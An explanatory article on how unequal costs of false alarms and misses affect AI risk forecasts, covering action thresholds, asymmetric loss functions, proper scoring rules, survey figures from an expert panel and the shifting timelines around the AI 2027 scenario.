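# Scoring and communicating AI risk forecasts when errors have unequal costs

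## What does it mean for errors in AI risk forecasts to have unequal costs?

An AI risk forecast estimates how likely some harm from artificial intelligence is, how large it will be, or when it will happen. Researchers gather these forecasts by surveying AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, and recently by asking AI models too. Companies and governments can use them when deciding whether to release a model, fund safety research or write a new law.

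A forecast can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning or precaution against a harm that would not have occurred, and a miss is a failure to warn or act when the harm does occur. The two rarely have equal costs. A company that holds back a safe model loses some revenue and makes its customers wait, but if it releases a dangerous one, the damage may be permanent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a common argument of this kind. It holds that governments should plan for an early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can), because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. People who accept this argument can still disagree about whether the unequal costs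 should change the forecast itself, the way it is scored, or only what people do with it.

### A probability, a point forecast and a decision

Arguments about AI risk often conflate probabilities, point forecasts and decisions. Cybercrime illustrates the difference. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a standing panel's forecasts of those losses in 2031 if AI capabilities progress rapidly. The median expert forecast was $70 billion, which is a point forecast, a single number that stands in for a range of possible outcomes. The experts also gave a probability, a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more. How much a bank should spend on fraud defences is a decision. A cautious bank might prepare for losses of $93 billion even if its own analysts think losses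 are three times as likely to stay below that. This would not be a mistake, and the bank would misreport its forecast only if it said it expected losses of $93 billion.

Point forecasts leave out a great deal of information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Shortening this to "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the 26-year range between those last two dates and the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach agreement this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives a probability of only about 40% by 2050, though medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly.

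Forecasts can also be about decisions, which makes them even easier to confuse with advice. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is a probability about what governments will do, not advice about what they should do.

### What current forecasts look like

These figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the panel is needed because public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce forecasts precise enough to prove false.

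The panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. Its main question defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period (more than 800 million people at today's population). Panelists gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe of this size under different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' probabilities without assuming any scenario.

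| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes the gap between the slow and rapid worlds as roughly five-fold, which holds for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the ratio is more than twelve, but a slight change in the experts' answers would change it a lot because one of the figures is only 0.08%. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to four leading AI models, and the median of their answers was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

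Smaller harms look far more likely. The ninth wave also included a question about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so the experts' figures imply a chance of around 30% by that year. Both groups most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone could therefore cite this survey correctly to report either that experts expect serious harm from AI or that they think an AI disaster is very unlikely. A percentage for "AI risk" means little until someone specifies the event, and until then nobody can judge how serious it would be to miss it.

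In their written explanations, some panelists expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before any death toll reached 10% of the world's population. A probability based on this expectation already assumes that precautions will be taken, so it would be circular to cite the low number as a reason not to take them.

### From a probability to an action

AI companies now regularly have to decide whether to delay a model's release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Two months later, Anthropic delayed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January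 did not satisfy the company (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

In the simplest case, the company either delays or releases now, and an immediate release either would or would not cause some serious harm. A loss function assigns a cost to each of the four combinations of action and outcome. In the table below, "cost" means the extra cost compared with the better action for that outcome, so a correct choice has a cost of zero.

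| | Immediate release would cause the harm | Immediate release would not cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0 | c_FA (false alarm) |
| Release now | c_miss (miss) | 0 |

The cost ratio is c_miss divided by c_FA, and the loss function is asymmetric whenever the two costs differ. Let p be the probability that an immediate release would cause the harm. A company that delays pays c_FA if the harm was never coming, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA. A company that releases pays c_miss if the harm arrives, so its expected cost is p × c_miss. Delay is cheaper on average when

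(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_miss

Adding p × c_FA to both sides turns this into c_FA < p × (c_FA + c_miss), and dividing by the bracket gives

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than waiting. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The threshold is 50% if the two errors cost the same, 10% if a miss costs 9 times as much, and 0.1% if it costs 999 times as much.

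Weather forecasters use a version of the same calculation, which *Predictability and economic value* illustrates with ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms, and going unprotected costs L if it does. A false alarm therefore costs C, and a miss costs L − C because the user saved the cost of protection. The threshold then simplifies to C / L. In machine learning, *Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives the formula in the form used here, using "false positives" for false alarms and "false negatives" for misses.

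The table simplifies by assuming that a delay removes the danger. If six weeks of extra work would only reduce the danger, the delay prevents less harm and the threshold rises. Expected cost is also only an average, and a company that could not survive one very large loss would care about the variance too. Stephenson's 2025 paper on early warnings of environmental hazards derives both the expected value and the variance of the total loss.

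More important, p has to be the probability relevant to the decision. LEAP's figure of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress covers all AI systems worldwide, so comparing it with a 1% threshold can't show that a particular company must delay a particular model. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a given action would change that probability.

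### What acting at 1% commits anyone to

Suppose a company faces 100 release decisions, each with a 1% chance of harm, and a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. If it always delays, it can expect 99 false alarms, at a total cost of 99 units. If it never delays, it can expect one miss, which also costs 99 units. At a 2% chance of harm, always delaying costs 98 units and never delaying costs 198, so delaying is the better policy even though 98 of the 100 delays can be expected to prevent nothing. The company can therefore consistently say that its model is very probably safe and that it will not release it yet.

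Outsiders therefore cannot infer how likely a company thinks harm is from its decision alone. OpenAI's "bar" is a threshold of some sort, but the delay alone shows at most that the company's probability of harm was above it. A company that puts the probability of harm at 20% will delay at any cost ratio above 4, while one that puts it at 1% will delay only if the ratio is above 99, but outsiders see the same delay in both cases. The absence of harm doesn't show that the forecast was wrong either, since a harm with a 1% or 2% probability nearly always fails to occur.

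Much therefore depends on the cost ratio, and false alarms also do harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. That gap doesn't measure the harm from a six-week delay, and many panelists doubted that treatments discovered by AI would matter much in the near term while poverty and weak health systems persist. But if the experts are roughly right, holding AI back for years could lead to more deaths, and anyone who assumed a ratio of 99 for such a policy would have to justify it.

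Sarma and colleagues add that the costs of excessive caution are easy to underweight because they are diffuse and delayed, and one cannot count the innovations that nobody pursued. They also warn that people can use the asymmetry to justify almost any level of precautionary spending. The formula supports this warning, because the threshold falls towards zero as c_miss grows without limit, and any precaution expected to avert the harm then passes the test.

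### Where the costs should enter

Few people would object to weighing costs when choosing an action. The dispute is over whether they belong anywhere else.

Some people would let unequal costs change the forecast itself. A forecaster who believes a risk is 0.3% might report 2% because they think officials ignore anything below 1%. This is called shading, which means moving a stated forecast away from one's belief because one kind of error is worse than another. Shading a probability looks like plain misreporting, but shading a point forecast is harder to condemn, because someone who must name a single year has to choose one from a range, and the best choice depends on which error is worse. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security and safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since facing a dangerous capability unprepared would be far worse than building evaluation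 capacity too early. They offer this as a planning assumption, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a prediction.

Evaluators could instead build unequal costs into the scoring rule, the formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. They could penalize a low probability before a disaster more heavily than a high probability before a year without one. Forecasters might respond by overstating the risk, unless the rule is also proper, meaning that they expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

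The remaining position, separation, keeps costs out of the stated probability and applies them only to the choice of action. In lecture notes for a weather-forecasting course, *Meteorology 5540*, the forecaster supplies accurate probabilities and the client decides when to act based on their own costs. Separation suits situations like the one Sarma and colleagues describe, in which a government official and a venture capitalist may accept identical forecasts and still choose differently.

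Separating the probabilities from the costs depends heavily on good probabilities, however. *Cost-Sensitive Learning* calls moving the threshold optimal when a model's probabilities are correct, but warns that a model with few examples of a rare event may learn very little about it. Even the best threshold is then applied to a poor estimate, and the costs may have to be included in training. The same choice arises in early-warning models for financial crises. *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* proposes either including policymakers' preferences between false alarms and missed crises in the estimation of the model, or using them only to fix the threshold in advance. Both methods performed as well as or better than the usual one, which tunes the threshold to past crises, so the comparison does not rule out either approach. Unlike financial regulators, forecasters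 of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity have no past cases to learn from.

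## How do unequal costs shift the best single-number forecast?

A forecaster's beliefs about when AGI will arrive form a probability distribution over the possible years, and a point forecast can report only one feature of it. For a given loss function, which measures how bad each error is, economists and statisticians choose the forecast with the lowest average loss, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. When errors in one direction are worse, the best forecast shifts to make those errors less likely. If forecasting too late is worse than forecasting too early, a forecaster can therefore name an early year without thinking that an early arrival is likely.

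### Equal costs: the mean and the median

Write Y for the year of arrival and x for the forecast. Squared loss charges (Y − x)², so an error of ten years costs a hundred times as much as an error of one. Its average splits into two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = variance of Y + (mean of Y − x)²

Here E stands for the average over the distribution. The forecaster can't change the variance, and the other part falls to zero when x equals the mean, so the mean is the best forecast under squared loss.

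Absolute loss is the size of the error in either direction, so a ten-year error counts ten times as much as a one-year error. If the forecast is year x, moving it slightly later brings it closer to the outcome if AGI arrives after x, and takes it further away if AGI arrives before x. The move lowers the expected loss as long as arrival after x is more likely than arrival before x. It stops helping at the median, where both are equally likely.

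Remote possibilities affect the mean and the median very differently. If a forecaster moves one scenario from 2090 to 2190, their mean becomes later but their median doesn't change.

### When a late forecast costs more

Suppose a government uses its forecast of when AGI will arrive to decide when to have emergency plans in place. Each year it maintains the plans before AGI exists costs 1 unit, and each year AGI exists without them costs 4, so a forecast that is too late costs four times as much per year of error as one that is too early. Economists call this lin-lin loss because the cost rises in a straight line in each direction. Clive Granger used it in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2010).

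Let F(x) be the probability that AGI arrives by year x, and consider moving the forecast later by one day. With probability 1 − F(x), AGI arrives after x and the government saves a day of unnecessary readiness, worth 1 unit per year. With probability F(x), AGI has already arrived and the government spends another day unprepared, at 4 units per year. Delay stops paying when the expected saving equals the expected cost:

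1 × (1 − F(x)) = 4 × F(x)

This gives F(x) = 1/5, so the best forecast is the 20th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 20% chance of having arrived. If c_late and c_early are the yearly costs of the two errors, the general formula is

F(x) = c_early / (c_early + c_late)

If forecasting too early and too late cost the same, the best single-number forecast is the 50th percentile, or median. If forecasting too late costs nine times as much as too early, the best forecast is the 10th percentile, and if forecasting too early costs four times as much as too late, it is the 80th.

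The fraction on the right has the same form as the action threshold, which is also 20% when a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, because both determine whether a probability is high enough to justify a precaution. The government should have its plans ready by the date when the chance that AGI already exists reaches 20%, which is the lin-lin forecast. That date is sensible for planning, but the government thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later.

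Real costs rarely rise in proportion to the number of years a forecast is off. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives a more general result, in which any increasing scale can replace calendar years. For example, a forecaster could measure errors in doublings of the waiting time, so that the gap between 5 and 10 years counts as much as the gap between 20 and 40. The 20th percentile remains the best forecast as long as late errors cost four times as much as early errors of the same size on the chosen scale.

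### When the cost accelerates

Under lin-lin loss the cost ratio is the same for small errors and large ones. That may be wrong for AI risk, since a government that is one year late might still catch up, while one that is twenty years late might not. The linex loss function, short for linear-exponential, allows for this. Varian introduced it in 1974, in work on valuing real estate. With e for the outcome minus the forecast, it is

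L(e) = exp(ae) − ae − 1

When a forecast is too late, e is negative. If a is also negative, the cost grows almost exponentially with how late the forecast is, but roughly linearly with how early it is. With a = −0.05, the cost of a forecast 10 years too late is 1.4 times that of one 10 years too early. The ratio is about 2 for errors of 20 years and 3.9 for errors of 40 years.

To find the best forecast, set the slope of the average loss to zero, which gives

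E[exp(a(Y − x))] = 1

If Y follows a normal distribution (the symmetrical bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², the left-hand side equals exp(a(μ − x) + a²σ²/2). This equals 1 when the exponent is zero, so

x = μ + aσ²/2

If a forecaster's mean is 2040, a = −0.05 and the standard deviation is 10 years, the variance is 100 and the best forecast is 2040 − 2.5, or 2037.5. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the variance is 400 and the best forecast is 2030. Doubling the standard deviation makes the correction four times as large, even though the mean and the loss function stay the same.

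Under lin-lin loss, the best forecast also moves further from the mean as uncertainty grows, though less steeply. The 20th percentile of a normal distribution lies 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the two forecasts would be about 2031.6 and 2023.2. The second date has already passed because a normal distribution with a mean of 2040 and a standard deviation of 20 years puts about a quarter of the probability before 2027. The normal distribution is convenient for showing how the correction works, but it is a poor description of when something that has not happened yet will happen.

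### Why a fixed correction fails

A simpler approach, which Granger proposed in 1969, is to make each forecast as usual and then add the same constant to allow for unequal costs. He called the method useful but sub-optimal. He also proved that, under fairly general conditions, the constant can be zero when the loss function is symmetric.

When outcomes are normally distributed with constant variance, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) shows that when the variance changes, the correction to the mean depends on how uncertain the forecaster is at the time. If the distribution isn't normal, the correction can also depend on other features, such as how lopsided the distribution is. Economists call this deliberate correction a bias. It makes forecasts too high or too low on average, but their average loss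 is lower than that of unbiased forecasts.

In the linex example, suppose a forecaster always subtracts ten years, which is correct when the standard deviation is 20. If the standard deviation falls to 10, the expected loss is 0.187, compared with 0.133 for the uncorrected mean and 0.125 for the right correction of 2.5 years. Christoffersen and Diebold derive the general result that a fixed correction based on average uncertainty does worse than no correction when uncertainty is low enough. A rule such as "assume AGI will come ten years sooner than the experts say" has this weakness.

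Point forecasts made under asymmetric loss are also hard to compare when uncertainty differs between people or changes over time. Two people with the same mean and loss function but different uncertainty could announce 2037.5 and 2030, and a listener would suppose they disagreed about AI progress. One person could move from 2030 to 2037.5 because new evidence had narrowed their range, and a newspaper would report that they now expected AGI later. In the 1994 version of their paper, Christoffersen and Diebold give an extreme example from finance, a series of shocks that past values don't help predict but whose volatility changes predictably. The best forecast of this series moves with the volatility under asymmetric loss, even though there is nothing useful to forecast under symmetric loss.

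A listener also can't infer the forecaster's beliefs from the number alone. A forecast of 2030 could be the linex optimum of someone whose mean is 2040 and whose standard deviation is 20, or it could come from someone who simply reports a mean of 2030. Only a record of the forecaster's past errors could begin to distinguish the two.

The formulas so far also assume that the loss depends only on the error. In AI policy, it may also depend on the date. A forecast that is five years too late could do more damage if AGI arrives in 2028, before many safeguards exist, than if it arrives in 2060. Christoffersen and Diebold give a numerical method for such cases, but the forecaster has to specify the loss function in much more detail. *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger, 1999) concluded that the mean is optimal only in a very limited class of situations and that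 forecasters generally need to provide the whole distribution. Each user can then find the best number for their own loss function.

### One timeline, five best forecasts

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive usually have a long tail of late dates, because it can't arrive before today but might take a century. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has this shape. One example has a median of 10 years from now and a log standard deviation of 0.8.

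| Feature | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then | When it is the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 5.1 | 20% | A year late costs 4 times a year early |
| Mode | 5.3 | 21% | Only a near-exact hit counts |
| Median | 10 | 50% | Absolute loss |
| Mean | 13.8 | 66% | Squared loss |
| 80th percentile | 19.6 | 80% | A year early costs 4 times a year late |

The mode, the most likely moment for AGI to arrive, is about two months from the 20th percentile. A forecaster who names the likeliest year and one who guards against predicting too late a date would therefore give practically the same answer, for unrelated reasons. "Most likely" also sounds much stronger than it is here, because the likeliest single year has only about a 7% chance of being right, and AGI has a 79% chance of arriving after the mode.

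Now suppose the forecaster becomes less certain, so that the log standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.2 while the median stays at 10 years. The mode falls from 5.3 to 2.4 years, and the mean rises from 13.8 to 20.5. Someone following the mode would say the forecaster's timeline had shortened, while someone following the mean would say it had lengthened.

The mode can also jump when the average moves much less. The Forecasting Research Institute ran surveys in 2025 and spring 2026 that asked where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies, with credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. The level that superforecasters most often rated likeliest was 7 in the first survey and 8 in the second. Among those who answered both surveys, the average expected level rose by only 0.39.

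### Telling the forecaster what to report

If one set of beliefs can justify any forecast from 5.1 to 19.6 years, nobody can judge a point forecast without knowing which feature of those beliefs the forecaster meant to report. Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulation of a volatile daily asset price. A "statistician" knows how the prices are generated and always forecasts the true mean. An "optimist" forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day. Gneiting compared them over 100,000 forecasts, using four common error measures. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. Lower scores are better.

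| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician told the measure in advance | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist, who knows nothing, narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error and easily beats her on percentage error. The optimist wins on relative error. The statistician loses on these three measures because she reported the mean, which is the best number only for the fourth, and not because her knowledge is at fault. The last row shows a forecaster with the same knowledge who is told the measure beforehand and chooses the best number for it. That forecaster matches or beats everyone on all four measures.

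Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast must first either disclose the scoring function, which is the formula that grades the forecast, or name the feature they want, such as the mean or the 20th percentile. If they name a feature, they must use a scoring function that is consistent for it, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report that feature. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and lin-lin loss with a cost ratio of 4 is consistent for the 20th percentile. If they request the median but grade it by squared error, forecasters whose mean and median differ would expect a worse score for reporting the median as asked than for reporting the mean.

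Without such instructions, unequal costs can enter by accident. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, absolute percentage error was the most widely used of the three measures he compared, used by 44% to 52% of respondents. It heavily penalizes a high forecast when the outcome is low, though it looks neutral. For the lognormal timeline above, the best forecast is 5.3 years under absolute percentage error and 19 years under relative error. An evaluator could move the best forecast by almost 14 years by choosing between these formulas for reasons unrelated to AI risk.

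Some features of a distribution cannot be graded this way. Gneiting proves that no scoring function is consistent for conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst part of a distribution. An official could grade forecasts of the cybercrime loss that has a 25% chance of being exceeded, but if the official asked only for the average loss in the worst quarter of cases, no formula would reliably reward an honest answer. This is a problem for AI risk forecasts, because people often care most about how bad the bad cases would be. The problem is smaller for the mode. Gneiting left open whether any scoring function is exactly consistent for it when outcomes are continuous, but an evaluator can come close by rewarding every forecast within a small margin of the outcome.

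### The most likely year in *AI 2027*

The best-known AI timeline of recent years was a mode, but many readers took it for another kind of estimate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass the best humans at every cognitive task by December 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

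Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates in the AI 2027 scenario were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Faster progress means earlier arrival, so this is roughly the 20th percentile for dates, which a cautious planner with a cost ratio of 4 would choose.

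This does not show that the authors shaded their forecast. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not a recommendation, and the most likely year is a reasonable setting for a story that needs specific dates. But a reader who took 2027 for a median would have thought the authors gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, which none of their published medians supports. Kokotajlo's was 2028 at the time and Lifland's was 2031.

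The confusion returned when AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model and several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its timeline. Its January 2026 reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists the errors in the coverage. Several articles had compared the old mode with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. That output is a third kind of number, and it can differ considerably from the median of the model's forecasts. For example, if AGI requires two independent stages, each with the lognormal timeline above, the two medians add up to 20 years but the median of the total is longer. The articles had also attributed this output to Kokotajlo, although the website's default settings were Lifland's.

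A fair comparison uses the same statistic from the same person. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about two and a half years later. Comparing his new median with the old mode of 2027 adds another year to the apparent shift. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but misstated the starting point and the size of the shift. The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

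The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved both authors' medians for an "Automated Coder" back to earlier dates. The term means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In its next update, the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government intervention to slow it down. Some authors had already been assuming this, but the project's supplementary materials had implied the opposite. A plot of these medians over time therefore mixes answers to two questions, and the question that allows for slowdowns would give later dates.

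### A median that assumes arrival

The LEAP expert panel's median year for AGI, 2050, also depends on the assumption that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such details can greatly change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

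The Forecasting Research Institute states in its text that the forecast assumes agreement before 2100, but the heading above it gives only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". The median expert gave agreement before 2100 an 80% chance, so the overall probability reaches 50% only when the probability under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A straight line between the panel's 50% and 75% dates, 2050 and 2065, reaches 62.5% in about 2058. Dropping the assumption therefore moves the median roughly eight years later. The table applies the same arithmetic to other cost ratios, treating the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all.

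| Cost of a year late, relative to a year early | Percentile to report | Best forecast if AGI arrives before 2100 | Best forecast without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25th | 2039 | About 2042 |
| Equal | 50th | 2050 | About 2058 |
| One third | 75th | 2065 | Between 2065 and 2100 |

A government deciding when to have emergency plans ready needs the overall probabilities in the last column, because it also pays for readiness if AGI never comes. With a cost ratio of 4, it would look for the year by which the overall probability reaches 20%, which is 2039, since 80% of 25% is 20%. The assumed distribution is more useful to someone who wants to know how old today's children will be if AGI arrives in their lifetime.

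Some best forecasts can't be determined without the assumption. The panel's answers put a 20% probability on agreement coming after 2100 or never, so the survey gives no date for the 90th percentile. To calculate the mean, a forecaster would also have to choose a year to stand for "never".

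## Can probabilities be scored with unequal penalties and still be reported honestly?

A forecaster who gives probabilities no longer has to choose a single number to stand for their beliefs, but an evaluator still has to grade the probabilities. The evaluator can penalize misses more heavily than false alarms without giving forecasters a reason to misreport. However, the obvious method, multiplying only the penalty for a miss, rewards forecasters for reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

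### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose a forecaster is answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system will cause at least 50 deaths by a certain date. The forecaster believes the probability of a yes is q and reports r. Most evaluators use one of two scoring rules, and lower scores are better under both.

| | Penalty if the harm occurs | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
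| Brier score | (1 − r)² | r² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln r | −ln(1 − r) |

Under the Brier score the forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to

(r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, and it is zero when r = q. Under the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r increases is

(r − q) / (r(1 − r))

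The slope is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so the penalty is again lowest at r = q. Both scores are therefore strictly proper, meaning that every report other than q has a worse expected score.

Statisticians use the same two formulas to train models that estimate probabilities. The logarithmic score is the most common choice, as Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) explain in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. Changing the formula affects the target that such a model learns in the same way that it affects a human forecaster's incentives.

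### Multiplying the penalty for a miss

Suppose an evaluator multiplies the penalty by w whenever the harm occurs. If A(r) is the original penalty when the harm occurs and B(r) the penalty when it doesn't, the forecaster now expects

wq × A(r) + (1 − q) × B(r)

Dividing by wq + 1 − q doesn't change which report is best, because that quantity doesn't depend on r. The result is the ordinary expected score of someone who believes the probability is wq / (wq + 1 − q). The original score was proper, so that person would report exactly this number, and so will our forecaster:

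r = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

The formula is the same for every strictly proper score, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. In terms of odds, the forecaster simply multiplies the odds they believe in by w.

| Belief | Best report if w = 9 | Best report if w = 99 | Best report if w = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% | 99% |

The reported probability reaches 50% exactly when the forecaster's belief reaches the action threshold for a cost ratio of w, which is 1% when w is 99. The reported number therefore already accounts for the unequal costs. An official who didn't know this might compare it with a 1% threshold and count the costs twice. The official would then act whenever the forecaster's belief was above about 0.01%, which is the right threshold only if a miss costs 9,801 times as much as a false alarm.

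Anyone who knows w can recover the belief by running the formula backwards:

q = r / (r + w(1 − r))

Outsiders rarely know w, and without it a report of 50% could mean a belief of 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Rounding also causes larger errors than usual. With w = 99, a report of 98% corresponds to a belief of 33%, and a report of 99% to a belief of 50%. If one forecaster believes 0.1% and another 10%, their average belief is about 5%, but converting the average of their reports back at the same w gives 1%. The median of an odd number of reports does convert back to the median belief, because the formula keeps forecasts in the same order.

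Machine-learning engineers meet this problem when they give one class of cases extra weight in training because it is rare or because errors on it are more serious. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) starts by observing that such weighting seems incompatible with calibration. The formula explains why, since a model that fits its weighted training data perfectly will state 50% for cases that turn out badly one time in a hundred. The weights may also affect how much a model learns, which Autor, Caplin, Martin and colleagues study through training experiments in *Misaligned by Design*.

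### Why asymmetric does not mean improper

The weighted score fails because it changes one penalty without changing the other. When a forecaster raises their report slightly, the penalty if the harm occurs falls and the penalty if it doesn't occur rises. For honesty to pay, these two changes must cancel out exactly when the report equals the belief. If the first penalty falls at a rate a(r) and the second rises at a rate b(r), the condition is

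r × a(r) = (1 − r) × b(r)

Multiplying a(r) by 99 breaks the equation. But the equation holds for any positive function m(r) if the evaluator sets a(r) = (1 − r) × m(r) and b(r) = r × m(r). A constant m gives the Brier score, and m(r) = 1 / (r(1 − r)) gives the logarithmic score. If m is larger for low reports than for high ones, the score is asymmetric but still proper.

Buja and colleagues plot a score of this kind, designed for a threshold of 25%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3. The table compares a rescaled version of that score with a Brier score that gives misses triple weight.

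| | If the harm occurs | If it does not | Best report for a belief of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Brier score | 3(1 − r)² | r² | 50% |
| Asymmetric proper score | 3(1 − r)⁴ | 6r² − 8r³ + 3r⁴ | 25% |

Both scores penalize the worst miss (reporting 0% before a disaster) by 3 points and the worst false alarm (reporting 100% when no disaster follows) by 1 point, but only the first score gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate.

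The word "asymmetric" has another meaning in this literature. Winkler pointed out in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) that the proper scores then in use were all symmetric, in the sense that a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects their worst result on events with a probability of one half. A forecaster who correctly gives 1% to every question has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for one who correctly gives 50%. The better score is not evidence of skill, because the first forecaster may only have looked up a base rate. Winkler developed a family of asymmetric proper scores that measure skill better and allow fairer comparisons between different situations. He applied one of them to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. These scores adjust for how easy a question is, not for whether a miss would be worse than a false alarm.

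Both meanings apply to a score from *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026). If the base rate is p, a report above p loses p points when the event doesn't happen, and a report at or below p loses 1 − p points when it does. Other reports lose nothing. With a base rate of 1%, the penalty is therefore 0.99 for a miss and 0.01 for a false alarm, a ratio of 99. A forecaster who believes the probability is q expects to lose (1 − q) × p by reporting above the base rate and q × (1 − p) by reporting at or below it. The first loss is smaller exactly when q is greater than p, so an honest report always minimizes the expected penalty. The drawback is that reports of 2% and 90% earn the same score when the base rate is 1%. The rule is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it can reveal only whether the forecaster thinks the risk is above the base rate.

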